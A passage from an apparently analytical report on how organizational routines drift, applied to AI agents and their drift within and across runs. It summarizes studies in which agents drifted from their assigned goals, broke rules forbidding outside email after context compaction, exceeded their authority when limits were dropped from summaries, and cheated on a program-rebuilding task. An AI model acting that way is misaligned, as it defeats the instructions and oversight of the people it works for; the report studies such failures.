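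Descent seems the best way to decide which runs belong to the same routine when studying drift. The steps then show how far the routine has moved, and the task is mainly useful for checking whether people have started to do something else. This combination leaves some cases unclear, but defining a routine by its steps alone would make large drift impossible, and defining it by its task alone would treat a replacement ordered from above as the same routine.

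### How common drift is

Studies of working organizations show that routines can change from within and that people often perform them in hundreds of ways. This is a weaker claim than the one in *Dynamics of Interrelated Routines* (Kremser and Schreyögg, 2016), which sums up the surprising finding of recent research as "Routines are ever changing, not stable." The studies do not show that most routines drift, or how far a typical one drifts in a year.

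The choice of cases is one reason for caution. Researchers who watch a routine for two years and see no change may find it hard to publish the result, especially in the field of routine dynamics. Pentland, Vaast and Wolf wrote about the dermatology clinics because they had noticed sudden changes in the data, and Kim and colleagues chose which weeks to study because of an upgrade. Feldman, by contrast, picked routines she expected to be stable. The event-log studies also come largely from Pentland and his collaborators, who used data from a few companies and hospital clinics.

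Other biases have the opposite effect and understate drift. Software often forces people to take steps in a certain order, so logs come disproportionately from work in which drift is hardest. Five months may also be too short for a slow change to show.

Some drift is probably normal wherever people have discretion and learn from one another, but large drift may be less common than the literature suggests. The invoice study is the best evidence that a routine can change without improving and without an obvious cause, but five months is too short to separate drift from seasonal change. With a longer record, such as the Norwegian construction company's log of about 58,000 invoices from 2001 to July 2007, a researcher could compare each December with earlier Decembers, and small invoices from regular suppliers only with similar invoices. Any steady change that remained would be much harder to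 attribute to the season or the mix of invoices.

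## What counts as the pattern, and whether an AI agent has one

When researchers compare event logs, they treat a lasting change in the links between actions as a change in the routine. This assumes that a routine's pattern consists of what people do. Feldman and Pentland originally described the pattern as an idea that participants hold, and one of their critics argues that a routine is a capacity, which may not show in anyone's behavior. Which definition is used matters for AI agents because they leave detailed records of what they do but may not hold ideas about it as the staff of a housing department do.

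### From an idea to "patterning"

Matsubayashi (2025), in *Theoretical Developments of the Ostensive Aspect in Routine Dynamics*, finds that the meaning of "ostensive aspect" changed in steps over some twenty years of work by Feldman and Pentland. In 2003 they defined it as "the ideal or schematic form of a routine". On this reading, a company's hiring pattern is what its staff understand hiring to be. Nobody can observe the ostensive aspect directly, and researchers studying it treated it variously as a general concept, a formal structure or a subjective understanding.

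Over the following years, Feldman and Pentland mostly explained what the ostensive aspect was not. In 2005 they distinguished it from written procedures. In 2011 Rerup and Feldman distinguished it from schemas, the shared assumptions and values that guide people's thinking, although Feldman had earlier given schemas much the same role. Matsubayashi argues that these distinctions made the concept easier to tell apart from related ones but left it less clear what the concept meant. For example, if the pattern of hiring is neither the hiring policy nor the staff's shared assumptions, it is hard to say what it is.

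In the 2012 simulation, the pattern is the accumulated history of past actions. This reading can be applied without knowing what anyone thinks, but it and the older reading can give different answers about whether a routine has changed. If a director persuades all her managers that they should check references before the interview, their idea of hiring changes immediately, but the history stays the same until someone hires. If managers who usually check references skip the check in ten hires in a row and regard each omission as a lapse, the history changes even though they still think the check belongs in the routine.

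In 2016 Feldman moved further from the original definition. As Matsubayashi recounts, she now rejected the view of the ostensive aspect as something in people's minds, and wrote that the term had given the false impression of an entity that exists apart from action. She instead proposed the verbs *patterning*, for how people's actions form a pattern, and *performing*, for how people produce actions from that pattern. Feldman and colleagues describe this as a stronger process view, in which the world consists of processes and a "thing" is only a convenient name for one. The weaker view is that the world contains things, which processes change.

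In 2019, Goh and Pentland made patterning measurable by defining it as forming new paths and dissolving old ones in a network of actions. They followed a video game company's project from development to delivery and found that the paths changed dramatically as the project's needs changed. Patterning suited Pentland, who had always preferred to study actions he could record, but for Feldman it reversed much of what she had written. Matsubayashi doesn't think patterning has settled the matter, and cites Yamashiro's objection that Feldman never specifies whose actions form the pattern, which leaves no way to distinguish an organization's routine from one person's. Keeping the 2003 definition's requirement of several actors would probably meet this objection.

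### What remains after five o'clock

In *The Concept of a Routine*, Hodgson (2004) argues that a routine is a capacity rather than a behavior. He imagines a firm whose staff work only from nine to five. If its routines were behavior, they would disappear every evening and reappear the next morning. Hodgson concludes that they persist overnight as capacities, provided that the staff remain able and disposed to work together again in the same context. He takes the argument from Aristotle, who opposed a school of philosophers who held that a thing has the capacity to act only while it is acting, which would mean that a builder loses his skill whenever he stops building.

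Nelson and Winter compared a routine to a computer program, but Hodgson (2023), in *How stable routines can empower varied behaviors*, complains that they used "routine" for both the program and its output. He gives the example of a firm that always adds 20% to the unit cost of its products. If costs swing wildly, so do prices, although the pricing routine stays the same. He concludes that a fixed routine can produce varied behavior because it responds differently to different cues.

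This seriously challenges some of the evidence for drift. In the invoice logs, for example, a change in the mix of invoices could have looked like drift even if the clerks' dispositions had stayed the same. To show that a disposition has changed, a researcher would have to present the same cue at two times and get different responses. Researchers can rarely run such a test in organizations, since no two vacancies attract the same candidates.

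Feldman and colleagues defend the opposite view with a comparison from the sociologist Norbert Elias. We say that the wind is blowing, as if there could be a wind that didn't blow. They argue that a routine, like the wind, exists only in action, as people and artifacts enact it, although a written procedure can exist without anyone following it.

The comparison doesn't really answer Hodgson. When the staff leave at five, they still have their memories and the forms in their drawers, which help them work in much the same way the next day. Feldman and colleagues could call the memories and forms the conditions for a routine instead of the routine itself, but then the dispute is largely about the word "routine". The two sides may also be closer than they appear. The same chapter describes work from 2020 in which Pentland and others distinguish the paths people take from the paths they could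 take, and ask how the range of possible paths changes. A possible path that nobody is currently taking looks a lot like one of Hodgson's capacities.

Hodgson's definition also allows routines to change from within. He holds that people form habits by repeating what they do, and that routines rest on those habits, so carrying out a routine once can change the capacity to carry it out again. His argument therefore concerns what would count as evidence of drift more than whether drift can happen.

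### The demand for individuals

Felin and Foss (2004), in *Organizational Routines*, object instead that research on routines came to neglect individuals. They are methodological individualists, who hold that explanations in social science should start from the actions of individuals. In their reading, Simon, March and Cyert did this, and the operating procedures that Cyert and March described were explicit rules that people had designed. Nelson and Winter then moved from a person's skills to a firm's routines by metaphor, without explaining how skills give rise to routines, and later writers treated routines as basic facts that explain what firms do. Felin and Foss argue that this leaves out what the individuals want and how they differed before they joined the firm, and that the supposed routine may be only a by-product of those things. Their later article, *Organizational Routines and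 Capabilities*, adds that research on routines had unnecessarily shifted its attention from intentional to unintentional behavior.

An account of drift could easily mislead by saying that a company's hiring routine had evolved over three years, when hiring had changed because two managers with strong opinions had joined.

The criticism drew several replies. Pentland (2010), in *The foundation is solid, if you know where to look*, pointed to theories based on close observation of people carrying out real routines. This defends Feldman's housing study well, because the study traces the damage inventory to one building director and explains why her colleagues wanted it, but it is a poor defense of the history matrix, which contains no people. Winter (2011), in *Problems at the Foundation?*, agreed that Felin and Foss had raised valuable points but found their assessment largely misdirected,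 because they assumed that behaviorist psychology had strongly shaped the literature. Hodgson and Knudsen, in *Poverty of stimulus and absence of cause*, accused Felin and Foss of posing a false choice between human agency and the environment.

In *The (proper) microfoundations of routines and capabilities*, Felin and Foss replied that their critics' responses reinforced a number of their points. But soon afterwards, Felin, Foss and colleagues (2012) took a broader position. They named three kinds of components beneath routines (individuals, social processes and structure) and included the interactions among them. Feldman's explanations from the housing department would fit easily under those headings. The demand that explanations refer to individuals is still useful as a rule of method. At the clinics that upgraded their software, a link between two actions was far more likely to survive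 if the same person carried out both, and a log without names would not have shown this.

### Looking for the pattern in an agent

A language model's *weights* are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds to text. They usually stay fixed while an agent works. If the pattern of a routine is a shared understanding, the weights are the obvious place to look for one. They give the model a general idea of hiring, and this idea is identical in every copy of the model, unlike the ideas held by people in a personnel office. The model can use it for the purposes Feldman and Pentland had in mind, since it can follow the usual steps, explain a past hire by them and respond to the word "hiring".

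It is debatable whether this amounts to understanding. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* that ascribing human-like agency to language models is problematic, because the models have no bodies and their development includes no genuine human experience. The model learned about hiring mostly from what other people wrote, rather than by taking part in it as a company's staff do.

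A more practical difficulty for studying drift is that the influence runs only from the idea to the performances. An agent could carry out a thousand unusual hires without changing the idea of hiring in its weights. Its understanding of the task can shift during a run as its context fills with its own earlier steps, but that understanding is lost when the run ends unless something saves it. On the 2003 reading, pattern and performance shape each other, so an agent has at most half of that loop.

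If the pattern is history, any record will do as long as the agent reads it in later runs. Logs of 10,000 runs don't affect an agent's work if no agent ever opens them. This interpretation is easy to check because, unlike a department manager's memory, the record can be deleted to see whether the agent goes back to its earlier behavior.

The history matrix gives every remembered run the same weight, but an agent's memory can give some runs more weight than others. An agent might save the note "call referees before the interview" after its third run and save nothing after the next hundred. The third run then has more influence than all the others together. Retention in agents therefore depends on what they write down as well as on how many runs the record covers.

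If the pattern is patterning, the agent's actions have to connect in ways that form and dissolve paths as the work goes on. In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, Canhui Liu (2026) observes that records of agents at work may show a recurring sequence of planning, retrieval, solving, verification and synthesis. (Peng Liu, who built the simulations of routines, is a different researcher.) But a sequence can recur because a designer fixed it. In the paper's tests with commercial and open-source models, one arrangement passed each task through a preset sequence of planning, solving, review and synthesis, and it averaged exactly three handoffs per run with both groups of models.

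An agent's behavior would be closer to patterning if its own actions made a path more likely. For example, an agent might reread a file after one failed edit and then begin to reread files after every edit. This can happen within a run because the earlier actions remain in the agent's context. For the habit to carry over to the next run, the agent again needs a record.

A routine also needs several actors. An agent that works alone has something more like a habit, while a system with separate planning and reviewing agents meets the condition more easily, as does an agent whose work a person checks. Successive runs of a single agent are a borderline case, like night-shift workers who never meet but leave notes for one another. The mechanism of drift in Peng Liu's simulation doesn't depend on whether there are several actors, because the program never represents who performs an action.

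Agents also make it easier to apply the critics' standards. All copies of a model have the same weights, so Felin and Foss's preferred explanation, that the individuals differed to begin with, cannot explain why copies start to behave differently. The difference must come from chance, the tasks, or something the copies read. Hodgson's test also becomes practical, because when an agent stops at five o'clock, its capacity remains on a disk as weights, instructions, saved notes and tools. Researchers can keep a copy from January, give it the same vacancy and candidates as the copy from June, and compare what the two do.

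### Whether agents only resemble organizations

In a review of research on routines, Canhui Liu concludes that the patterns in AI agents' work resemble routines because they recur and coordinate interdependent actions, but differ because they lack the human agency, memory and situated repair through which people enact routines. Later in the article, however, Liu writes that groups of agents do "enact recurrent routines visible in traces". Liu's description of agentic AI as a partial analogue of human organization is compatible with both statements, but leaves open which findings about routines apply to agents.

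AI agents' lack of *agency* matters for some kinds of change. According to Canhui Liu, an agent assigned to review work does so because its role, prompt, permissions and validation rules call for it, not because it belongs to a profession. Much of the change in the housing department came from people who disliked a result or raised their own standards. Having the same steps in its work is not enough reason to expect an agent to do either. But a routine can drift without such motives. For example, managers who copy their last ten hires can lose the reference check by chance.

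The objection about memory is weaker. Agents don't remember as people do, but Canhui Liu also describes groups of agents that store information in prompts, logs and shared databases. In one arrangement, all the agents read and write to a common store of tasks, evidence and criticism. Liu warns that if such a store preserves an error, the group can go on working as if it were true. A mistake in one run can therefore shape later runs, even if the store isn't memory in the human sense.

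*Repair* is harder to judge. An agent can read an error message and try something else, so it does adapt within a run, but it usually lacks the organization's experience of past trouble. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* that the AI receives only the procedure, while the organization also draws on exceptions, judgments and a history of repairs. Their example is a policy that tells staff to show empathy to upset customers before discussing a solution. The policy doesn't mention the customer who only wanted to know the amount of her refund and grew angrier with each expression of sympathy, but experienced staff would remember her. An agent with only the policy has to guess that such customers exist, and may make the same mistake in every run.

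Research on routine dynamics offers some support for including AI agents. In their 2016 essay, Feldman and colleagues count things as well as people among the participants in a routine, and mention garbage trucks and pricing models. But one of the essay's core observations is that the actors in routines are knowledgeable and often reflective. A garbage truck also takes part in a routine alongside its crew, so it is a weak precedent for a routine with no people in it.

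Canhui Liu's results also suggest caution about applying findings from human groups to AI agents just because the two are arranged alike. In a simulation of 8,000 office tasks, a committee of agents that debated in ordinary prose scored 42 points lower on quality than a single agent. Liu argues that a committee of people can pool different views, while copies of similar models may only paraphrase one another's errors. However, Liu built such penalties into the simulation and did not include a committee in the tests with real models, so the result illustrates the argument more than it tests it.

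An AI agent's repeated runs seem enough like an organizational routine to ask whether they drift too, because drift requires only variation and some way for one run to affect the next. But agents may drift for different reasons than people do, or at a different speed.

### The system prompt is an artifact

An agent's system prompt should be kept separate from the ostensive aspect, for the same reasons that a hiring policy should be kept separate from the general idea of hiring. The two are easy to confuse because the prompt is general, guides every run, and may be the only description of the work that the agent gets. Li and Zhao come close to treating them as the same when they equate the ostensive aspect with the abstract description of a routine.

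Carrying out the work does not change the prompt, but two models can follow the same prompt in different ways because each has its own general idea of the task. If the prompt tells an agent to "check references where appropriate", when a check is appropriate depends on the model. In Hodgson's terms, the capacity belongs to the model, prompt, tools and saved notes together.

The prompt influences an agent's behavior more than the poster in the workshop influenced the mechanics', because its text is in the model's input every time. It is still an artifact, though an unusually effective one. Treating it as the pattern itself would also settle the question of drift by definition, since an agent with an unchanged prompt would have an unchanged routine no matter what it did.

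### What can carry a change forward

With the weights and the prompt fixed, a change in an agent's behavior has to be carried by something else.

| Carrier | How long it can last | Example from hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Context of the current run | Until the run ends | The agent skips one reference check, and the record of this leads it to skip the next |
| Agent memory | Until the agent or a person deletes it | A saved note recommends calling referees before the interview |
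| Shared files | As long as later runs use them | One run drops a column from the shortlist template, and later runs copy the template |
| People who edit the prompt | Until the next edit | A manager likes the results of a shortcut and writes it into the instructions |

Shared files are an easily overlooked way for an agent's earlier runs to affect later ones. A developer may switch off the agent's memory and believe that each run starts afresh, while the agent still reads documents or code it wrote the week before. These files can affect its behavior even if they contain no explicit lessons, because a model may continue in the style of what it reads.

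Agents whose prompts people edit are a special case, since their instructions are no longer fixed. Each edit is a deliberate change made at a known time, so it counts as a redesign. But if a manager makes forty small edits in a year, each in response to the latest runs, the combined result may be one that nobody decided on. In that case, the routine that the manager and the agent carry out together drifts, much as a series of sensible fixes to a company's hiring process can make it take twice as long.

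An agent with none of these carriers between runs has a retention of zero (R = 0 in Peng Liu's model). Its runs can still vary, and it may misread the prompt the same way every time, which produces a wide gap between rule and practice from the first day. But the runs cannot build on one another. If such an agent skips the reference check in one hire out of ten, purely by chance, then even after ten omissions in a row, the chance of skipping it on the eleventh hire is still one in ten. Managers who copy their last ten hires would never do the check again after the same streak.

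An agent of this kind may still drift within a single long run.

### Other causes of change

An agent's behavior can also change over several months for reasons unrelated to its earlier runs. The provider may replace the model with a newer version under the same product name, which changes the weights. Someone may edit the prompt and forget to mention it, or the surrounding software may add text, such as descriptions of new tools. In either case the model reads different instructions, although the developer may believe they are unchanged. These changes resemble the privacy controls at the dermatology clinics, which altered the log without the dermatologists' knowledge.

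A shift in the mix of tasks is harder to spot because nobody has changed the agent. Suppose an agent skips the reference check in 5% of simple hires and 30% of complicated ones. In January, 20% of hires are complicated, so it skips the check in 10% of all hires. By June, 60% are complicated and it skips the check in 20% of all hires, even though it would treat any particular hire as it did in January.

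To rule out these causes, a researcher can fix the model version, save all the text the model receives in each run, and have the agent repeat the same set of tasks at intervals. Each task needs many repetitions, since a model can respond differently to identical text. If the agent's behavior still changes, restoring the notes and shared files from January should show whether changes to them were the cause.

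Even then, the change may not be endogenous. A user might have told the agent in March that the law now forbids calling referees without written consent, and the agent might have saved a note of this in its memory. The note would carry the change from run to run, but the change began with an outside shock. A researcher has to trace the note back to the run that produced it to find out whether it came from the agent's own earlier actions or from something it was told.

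## Drift within one long run under an unchanged system prompt

An agent that saves nothing between runs can still drift during a run, because its earlier steps stay in its context. The system prompt stays the same length, but hundreds of steps can accumulate after it, and each one is also an example of how to do the work.

### Copying, inattention and loss

Suppose a company gives an agent 200 job applications to process in one run, with a system prompt that requires two references for each applicant. One of the 14th applicant's referees doesn't reply, and the agent completes the file with a single reference. When it starts the 15th, its context contains the instruction, thirteen files that follow it and one that doesn't. Language models are trained to predict how a text continues, and they can pick up a way of doing a task from a few examples. The 14th file therefore makes the agent a little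 more likely to accept a single reference for the 15th applicant. If it does, it becomes more likely still to accept one for the 16th.

Xu and colleagues found in 2022 that even in ordinary text, the more often a sentence appears in the context, the more likely a model is to produce it again. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail, cites this result.

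The agent could also start accepting single references for reasons unrelated to its earlier files. The model may give less weight to the prompt as the context grows. Or the software that runs the agent may replace a long context with a summary, a step called *compaction*, and the summary may omit the instruction.

Of these causes, copying is the most similar to drift in an organization, where one hire becomes a precedent for the next. Experimenters can tell the causes apart by changing one thing at a time.

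| Cause | Is the instruction still in the context? | Change that should restore the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Yes | Correct the earlier deviations in the record |
| Inattention | Yes | Give the instruction more weight, for example by repeating it |
| Loss | No | Put the instruction back |

Simply shortening the context is a poor test, because it removes the bad examples along with the length.

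### How far a fixed prompt limits copying

A small model, devised for this report and not taken from the experiments, illustrates how much difference the prompt can make. At each step, the agent follows the prompt with probability a and otherwise copies one of its earlier steps. A step that would have conformed to the prompt instead deviates with probability v, by chance or through a misreading.

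Let p be the share of deviations in the long run. The agent copies a deviation with probability (1 − a)p. The remaining steps would conform, but a fraction v of them deviate anyway. Together these must add up to p:

p = (1 − a)p + v[1 − (1 − a)p]

Solving for p gives:

p = v / [1 − (1 − v)(1 − a)]

If one conforming step in a hundred goes wrong (v = 0.01), the results are as follows.

| How often the agent follows the prompt (a) | Long-run share of deviations (p) |
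|---|---|
| Always (1) | 1% |
| Half the time (0.5) | 2% |
| One step in twenty (0.05) | 17% |
| Never (0) | 100% |

An agent that consults the prompt only half the time does almost as well as one that always does. Consulting it at even one step in twenty keeps deviations in the minority. In Peng Liu's moving window, a practice could die out once the last run that included it left the window, but a prompt never drops out of the record. A prompt that the agent rereads and obeys therefore puts a limit on drift, however long the run. Rereading alone doesn't help, because an agent that reads the prompt and then copies its last file has an *a* of zero.

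The share of deviations may take so many steps to settle that many real runs would end first. With a at 0.05, an agent that always copies its latest step has a 16% chance of deviating by step 50. An agent that copies steps picked at random from its whole record will have deviated in only about 6% of its first 1,000 steps, because it still copies from its early steps, which were mostly correct.

The model treats *a* as constant, but inattention would lower it as the context grew, and losing the instruction would set it to zero. The 100% in the last row is also too pessimistic for most instructions, because it assumes that only the prompt can correct a deviation. A language model without an instruction still has tendencies from its training, which sometimes match what the instruction required.

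### Chatbots that take on each other's instructions

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds under different system prompts. For example, one copy might have to reply in French and the other to be joyful about everything. At each round, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question, and a short program scored how well the answer followed the prompt. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less as the rounds went on. GPT-3.5 also drifted within eight rounds.

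Li and colleagues suspected that the drift came from declining attention to the system prompt. Attention is the weight a language model gives each earlier piece of text when it predicts the next word. In the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly level within a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Raising that share helped the chatbot keep to its instructions, with less harm to its other abilities than two existing remedies caused. This result fits the explanation, although the researchers acknowledge that their attention measurements show only that attention to the system prompt and adherence to it decline together.

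They also found that the chatbot gradually adopted its partner's instruction, which inattention doesn't explain. A model that had lost track of the order to speak French would presumably answer in ordinary English, not start expressing great joy. The chatbot seems to have copied the lines it was reading, in this case its partner's. Both models are now several generations old, so the experiment is better evidence of how drift can happen than of how often it happens today.

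### Errors that lead to more errors

The cleanest test of copying is in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave models a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers. Each turn supplied a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

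Even when all the earlier answers were correct, most models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. This decline almost disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters. But the models, including the largest, became less accurate as the researchers put more errors into the record. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. The record was equally long each time, so neither length nor a missing instruction can explain it. The models seem to have picked up a general tendency to get the sums wrong, without repeating one particular wrong action. This is a looser kind of copying than accepting one reference because the last file had only one.

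Qwen3 thinking models, which reason in writing before they answer, did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may direct these models toward getting the task right rather than continuing the existing text. The software also deletes their reasoning from earlier turns, which leaves less to copy. For models that don't reason first, removing old turns from the context helped, but asking them to check their own answers only partly worked.

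Repetition need not cause errors when each step is easy enough. In a test described in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models only had to add one to a written counter, and they kept the count over runs so long that they would have failed to keep the running total.

Agents with more varied tasks also seem to imitate themselves. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in eight settings, including mazes, web shopping and games. Qwen3-8B scored 54.4 on average with its whole history in the context and 64.9 with only the last six rounds. It did best, at 68.9, when the software let the history grow to twelve rounds and then cut it back to one. Adding summaries of the deleted rounds gave 68.8, so the benefit came mostly from deleting them. As the history grew, the models paid more attention to their own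 earlier replies and less to the system prompt. When writing each word of a new reply, they paid particular attention to words at about the same position in earlier replies, as one would expect if they were using those replies as templates.

This result is less direct evidence of copying than the rewritten sums, because the scores measure success at the task and deleting rounds shortens the context as well as removing examples. In *DeLoop* (2026), a study of agents that get stuck repeating an action, agents still got stuck when their summaries were designed to preserve their past actions, which helps rule out forgetting as the only cause.

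### Agents that keep pursuing the wrong goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied drift from a goal. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund and were instructed in the system prompt either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random variations of each setting, and scored drift from 0 to 1.

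In one setting, agents received emails and news articles that pressed them toward the opposite goal. When the prompt only stated that the goal was profit, their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling them in the prompt to pursue profit alone and ignore emissions greatly reduced the drift. Much of the change was exogenous, because the pressure came from messages the researchers wrote. Once an agent began to drift, it also received news articles praising its new strategy.

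In another setting, the prompt told the agent to build up the fund through profitable investments first, then switch to low emissions once it reached a certain size. The longer the first phase lasted, the worse the agents were at switching. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after a first phase of 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). But it sometimes failed to sell all the shares it already had.

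To find the cause, the researchers replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Nearly all the drift scores fell considerably, so distance from the prompt was not the main cause. They then restored the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with meaningless strings of characters. The agents drifted more when the context contained more of these strings. This suggests that agents drift by copying their earlier replies, but an agent that copies gibberish can't trade at all, which is different from pursuing the wrong goal. Most of the correlations between this test and the original one were also not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

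The agents in the switching test had also behaved correctly in the first phase, when the prompt told them to seek profit. Their mistake was to keep copying that behavior for too long. Copying can either cause drift or help prevent it. Arike and colleagues suggest that agents under pressure from emails kept following their instructions partly by repeating their own first, correct responses. A record of correct responses helps an agent continue to respond correctly, much as ordinary hires help to maintain a company's usual way of hiring.

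### Inheriting another agent's record

Newer models drift far less in the same simulation. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reports 30-step runs with models that included GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Only the older GPT-4o mini drifted beyond minor fluctuations.

The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had them continue the run for ten steps under the original prompt. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning adopted the drift and generally took it further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning usually identified the right goal but had trouble carrying it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal.

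This shows that a bad record can make a good agent drift, but not that the agent would have produced such a record by itself. All the models continued the same drifted run and inherited its investments, so the peculiarities of that run may have affected the results. In a related test, several models put new money into the right shares but did not sell the wrong ones they already held. Keeping those shares counted as drift in their scores, even though their new decisions were correct.

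In another experiment, a model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers edited the system prompt to require low emissions but left the rest of the context, including the model's own record, unchanged. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently went on seeking profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning in most runs. This was not drift, because the prompt had changed, but it is a good test of how strongly a model follows the prompt when its record conflicts with it. In the small model above, the value of *a* seems to have been close to 0 for the models that carried on and close to 1 for those that switched, at least in this task.

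Drift also depends on the task. In another test, the same models had to rank emergency patients by whether they had insurance, while messages and deaths among the waiting patients put pressure on them to rank by medical need. Most recovered well from GPT-4o mini's drifted record, and only Qwen3-235B kept drifting noticeably. Menon and colleagues think this is mainly because sorting a queue leaves less room for interpretation than managing a portfolio. They also found that how readily a model obeyed the system prompt over a user who contradicted it was a poor predictor of whether it would resist drift.

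### Whether drift levels off

Under the small model, drift should level off as long as the agent sometimes obeys the prompt. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) report this pattern in *Drift No More?*. They tested 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1 models and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. At each turn, they measured how far a model's predictions for the next words differed from those of GPT-4.1, which they treated as a model that keeps to the goal. In one task, the models had to keep rewriting a passage in a formal style while a user asked for more and more informality. In another, the models played customers of a shop or an airline. The gap from GPT-4.1 went up and down but did not keep growing.

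Dongre and colleagues explain this as an equilibrium between random disturbances and a restoring force. To detect the force, they plotted the gap's change from one turn to the next against its current size. A downward slope means large gaps tend to shrink. The slopes for GPT-4.1 and the two LLaMA models were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43.

But we would also see a slope near −1 if the gap varied randomly around a fixed average and no turn affected the next. An unusually large gap would then usually be followed by a smaller one, just as a very high roll of a die is usually followed by a lower one. In the small model, an agent that copied its latest step 95% of the time would have a slope of about −0.06, and the slope would reach −1 only if the agent never copied. The measurements therefore look more like very little copying than like copying that the prompt holds in check. They also cover only about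 eight to ten turns, too few to rule out drift that builds up slowly.

Reminding the models of their goal helped on the whole. In the customer conversations, reminders at turns 4 and 7 reduced the average gap by 6% to 12%, and another model's ratings of their behavior rose from about 2.8 to about 3.4 out of 5. The effect on the supposed equilibrium is less clear. In the rewriting task, reminders lowered the estimated equilibrium from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller LLaMA model but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger one. The smaller model's slope with reminders was −2.44, which, taken literally, would mean swings that grow each turn instead of settling.

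*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports a much worse outcome, in which drift speeds up over time and the task success rate falls from 87.3% to 50.6%, a relative drop of 42%. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, not from deployed agents. The observation windows of up to 18 months were simulated too, though the paper's limitations section makes the data sound real by mentioning them and data from financial services. The results depend on the simulation's assumptions about how agents change, so they can't show whether drift in real agents speeds up or levels off.

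### Instructions lost in a summary

Most coding agents now compact their context into a summary when it is nearly full. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined what these summaries leave out. In one test, an agent had to rebuild an existing program without copying it, going online or wrapping the original in new code. These three rules appeared in the first user message, and the software explicitly prompted for summaries that kept any lasting constraints.

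On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65. The model writes each summary from the previous one, so a dropped rule cannot return. Averaged over all compactions, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. All three models have successors that may write better summaries.

The loss can be hard to notice because the work may not suffer. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, compacting more often didn't measurably change task scores. An agent can reread its files to see what it has built, but the files don't show what it was forbidden to do. Salle and colleagues found the same imbalance in 44 real coding sessions where users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary omitted 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those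 about what to leave alone.

Losing a rule from the context does change what agents do. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break it. No model did so with the full context. After one compaction, they broke the rule in 30% of cases, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Violations stayed at 0% when the summary kept the rule and rose to 38% when it dropped the rule. Models that had never received a rule did the forbidden thing 47% of the time, so their ordinary behavior happened to comply in the other 53% of cases.

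This drift comes from forgetting the rule, and there is no sign that the agent is copying its own earlier misconduct. In a further test, GLM-5.1 obeyed the rule throughout an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens, broke it 60% of the time when Chen removed it from the summary, and obeyed it again once he put it back. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents likewise never exceeded their authority with the full context or with a summary that kept their limits, but did so in 87% of cases when the summary left the limits out. If earlier misconduct had been the cause, restoring a sentence or two would probably not have fixed the problem so completely.

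In tests with three models, Chen found that compaction caused no additional violations when the rule was in the system message, which the software preserves word for word. The violation rate rose by 50 percentage points when the rule came from the user, by 45 when it came from a memory entry and by 33 when it came from a tool's output. A fixed system prompt therefore protects the instructions it contains, but an agent may lose others that it receives during the run. If the hiring agent's prompt requires two references and a manager adds in the first hour that nobody may contact an applicant's current employer, the agent may lose the manager's rule but keep the requirement for references.

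Copying and forgetting may also reinforce each other. In the program-rebuilding test, agents that cheated began before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't have started it. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may instead cause the rules to go missing, because a model that is breaking a rule may be less likely to restate it in its summary. An early deviation could then remove the instruction that might have corrected it, but they did not test this.

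## Drift across runs through memory, examples and self-written instructions

An agent that drifts during one run starts afresh in the next unless it has saved something. Many agents save material so that they don't have to solve the same problem from scratch every time. This memory is a form of retention, like the last ten hires in Peng Liu's model, but it rarely works as a moving window. Many agents look up whatever saved material best matches the current task, however old it is. If a hiring agent has dealt with only one applicant from abroad, it will probably look up that file when the next one applies, even after thousands of other hires.

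How much one run affects later runs depends on the agent's design. An old example affects only tasks that resemble it, whereas an instruction file affects every run.

| What the agent saves | What decides whether it stays | How a later run uses it | How an error can spread |
|---|---|---|---|
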